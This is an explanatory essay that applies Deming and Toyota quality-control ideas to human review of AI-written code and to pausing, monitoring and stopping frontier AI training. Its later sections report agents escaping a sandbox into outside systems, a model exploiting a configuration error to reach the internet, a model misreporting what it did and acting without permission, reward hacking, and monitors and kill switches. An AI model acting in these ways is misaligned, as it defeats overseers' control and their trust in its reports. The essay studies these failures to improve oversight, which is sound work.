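Better processes reduce the need for human review, but they don't show how much should remain. Deming's all-or-none rule can help developers decide. Under this rule, checking everything is worthwhile when the defect rate times the catch rate times the cost of a defect that gets through is more than the cost of a check.

The figures in this example are invented. A review takes 15 minutes, the reviewer finds half of the defects, and each missed defect causes 20 hours of later work. Reviewing a defective change therefore saves an average of 10 hours, so review breaks even when 2.5 percent of changes are defective (0.25 hours divided by 10 hours). At that rate, 25 of every 1,000 changes are defective. Reviewing all 1,000 takes 250 hours and catches an average of 12.5 defects, which saves 250 hours.

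The table gives the total hours that 1,000 changes cost, counting both reviews and escaped defects.

| Kind of review | 5% of changes defective | 2% of changes defective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 |
| 15 minutes, catches 50% | 750 | 450 |
| 5 minutes, catches 20% | 883 | 403 |
| 5 minutes, catches 10% | 983 | 443 |

Rushing a review doesn't necessarily raise the break-even rate, because the review also takes less time. If it takes a third as long as a careful review and catches 20 percent of defects, the rate falls slightly, to about 2.1 percent. But when 5 percent of changes are defective, the rushed review saves less than half as much time as the careful one. If it catches only 10 percent of defects, the break-even rate rises to 4.2 percent and the review saves almost no time. Approving a change without reading it takes little time and saves none, whatever the defect rate. Each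 reviewer's load roughly doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, but nobody knows which row of the table those reviewers had moved to.

Improving the model affects whether careful review is worthwhile more than improving the reviewer does. If the defect rate falls from 5 to 2 percent, careful review of ordinary changes takes 50 hours more than it saves. The remaining defects may also be harder to see, and if the reviewer catches only a quarter of them, the defect rate at which review breaks even doubles to 5 percent. But in a payment system, where an escaped defect might take 200 hours to deal with, careful review would still save time at any defect rate above 0.25 percent. As models improve, the rule therefore limits human review to changes where mistakes have serious consequences.

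Review may take more than 15 minutes of people's time. Bhati cites a Google study in which authors spent about an hour actively working on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. Adding that hour would raise the break-even rate to 12.5 percent, but that estimate is too high because authors spend some of the hour fixing real faults.

Preventing defects can require much less work than either reviewing changes or skipping review. Suppose an automatic check takes ten hours to write and eliminates a fifth of the defects. If a team makes 1,000 changes a month and 5 percent are defective, the check prevents 10 defects a month, 5 of which careful reviewers would have missed, and saves 100 hours a month.

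Few companies know their own defect rate, and published studies don't give a clear answer. Stolze and Strässle cite a study of 302,600 AI-written commits in which quality problems persisted and accumulated. They also cite an experiment with 151 professional developers, which found no significant difference in how easily other people could maintain code written with and without AI.

A company that stopped reviewing routine changes would lose its best source of information about them. Deming's answer was to keep examining some. Suppose reviewers read 200 randomly chosen changes a month, 2 percent of changes are defective, and reviewers catch half of the defects they see. They will find two defects a month on average. If the defect rate doubled, they would find four, but chance could easily produce that difference in a single month. A small sample can reveal a severe decline in quality, but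 it would take many months to show a modest one.

### Who can stop a training run?

In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly stopped parts of its own work. In July, agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from the environment meant to isolate them and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which runs a large repository of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which could resume.

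On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the incident, had reached the "Critical" level in its risk framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI therefore also paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

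It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place.

These were company decisions about problems that had already appeared, like Akio Toyoda's halt of production over sticking pedals. The August post also contains a rule that works more like the andon. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the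 alarm is false. Similarly, a Toyota line stops if nobody has resolved the problem by the fixed position, so neither rule requires anyone to be certain that something is wrong before work stops.

Monitoring of this kind takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 percent of what the monitored activity uses. Toyota similarly sets aside staff time by keeping team leaders free to answer calls.

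The system got a real test in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitors, which raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. That replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI had already used what it learned in July to strengthen its safeguards.

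After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of the company's own agents tested the research environments during the pause and found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. Toyota's trainers would recognise this sequence of stopping, looking for causes and making repairs.

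But OpenAI, which wanted to resume training, also judged whether it was ready to do so. In October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that assess AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, and that they had not verified the repairs.

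In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for different reasons. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model lacked the habit of stopping when something is doubtful, which jidoka depends on.

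Shelving the model was final inspection, and it kept the model from reaching customers. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further, which in a factory would be rework. But while a better jig at the bracket plant improves the next batch of brackets, further training can undo an improvement that earlier training achieved. At the beginning of September, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model so far, yet the next version was worse.

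OpenAI later made it easier to stop a single research job. In November it announced Control Room, a central service whose permission every job needs before a model produces output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a job involving agents also needs an approved safety case, a document arguing that the work is safe enough. Once somebody orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request. Toyoda's loom had the same property, since the tension of an unbroken thread kept it running.

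CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can trigger the stop, and that OpenAI has not published how often this has happened or how many alarms were false. A low number of stops could be a good or bad sign, as with Ohno's line that never stopped.

Fewer people can approve a training run than can stop a job. Thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the approvers under OpenAI's guidelines. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management decides. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it went to customers. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the decisions.

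Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made the more explicit promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy. Competition makes such a promise hard to keep, because a developer that stops alone loses time while its rivals carry on. OpenAI could also change its rules for pausing, since it wrote them itself.

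### Can a model learn to pass the check?

Inspecting a bracket doesn't change it, but grading a model during reinforcement learning does, because training adjusts the model according to the grader's score. If an attempt fools the grader, training makes similar attempts more likely. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Bhati cites a test of long programming tasks in which it occurred in 13.8 percent of the runs.

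Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, 10 succeed and 2 only look successful to the grader. Training rewards all 12, so a sixth of what it reinforces is cheating. As training continues, the model will tend to rely more on whichever way of scoring is easier to repeat. A grader that misses 2 of 90 bad attempts would be excellent for inspecting metal brackets, but training makes the bad attempts it misses more common.

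In a factory, only people can learn to get past inspection. A driller whose pay depends on the gauge may learn which bad holes it passes. The models of Lu and of Nikoofal and Gümüş assume that a careless worker or supplier faces the same catch rate every time. Once the thing being checked adapts, the break-even calculation can't rely on the catch rate measured at the start.

OpenAI's post of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of each reinforcement learning run on an advanced model before continuing it, ideally with a full safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard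 to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several guidelines that apply source inspection to training. Under these guidelines, developers should review the training tasks by hand and with agents, adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit a task, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If developers remove a badly designed task before training, the model can't learn from it.

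Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI recommends not showing this reasoning to automated graders, a guideline with no counterpart in a factory. If graders had access to it, training could reward reasoning that looked acceptable, and the reasoning would be less useful to monitors.

Shingo wanted the result of every check to reach the process as fast as possible. A developer who follows OpenAI's advice has to keep some results out of training so that the check stays informative. People can still use what the monitors find to repair a faulty grader or task. But if they keep adjusting the training until the monitors stop finding problems, they may get a model whose problems the monitors miss instead of one that behaves better. To tell which they have, they need a check that played no part in the adjustments.

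The same doubt applies to good test results. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard security tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never tried. Astra may be better behaved, but OpenAI had trained it with particular attention to staying within its authorised scope, so tests that resemble that training are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

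Outsiders may be able to help clarify this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

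He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. Shingo's distinction between errors and defects supports this. A pin that stops a driller from loading a blank backwards prevents the defect, but a plant that records how often this happens can also find out why the driller keeps making the error.

### Tasks without limit, and errors nobody can prevent

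Unlike the bracket plant, which makes one product to one drawing, a general-purpose model gets requests that its developer never imagined. The Futurium post gives this as one of the main reasons why testing can't keep up. A model that doesn't change may have a stable error rate on a stable mix of tasks, and a user could then treat it much like a drill in statistical control. But the mix of tasks shifts when people change what they ask for.

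Suppose a model makes errors in 1 percent of routine changes to code and 10 percent of unusual ones. If 5 percent of a company's requests are unusual, the overall error rate is 1.45 percent, below the 2.5 percent at which review becomes worthwhile. If staff come to trust the model and 30 percent of their requests are unusual, the rate rises to 3.7 percent, although the model is the same. The company would do better to decide for each type of task whether to review it, instead of using one average, just as a buyer with labelled lots would inspect only the worse ones. It would also need to notice when a request is unusual, and the person making the request may not know that it is.

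It may not yet be possible to prevent some errors, as Deming thought was the case with faults in integrated circuits. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm from its most advanced models during research, so it relies heavily on isolating and monitoring them. Like Deming, though, it puts prevention first, saying that these safeguards can't replace good alignment as models become more capable and that it wants future models never to trigger them.

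Chip makers could test every circuit cheaply and consistently because they knew what a working circuit does. Some AI output can be tested in a similar way. A compiler can confirm that a program's types are correct, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. Other output is harder to check. To check a model's summary of a contract, somebody has to read the contract, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save. Where a mistake in such work would be very serious, the closest thing to a reliable check is the one Deming recommended to banks, in which two people do the work separately and compare the results.
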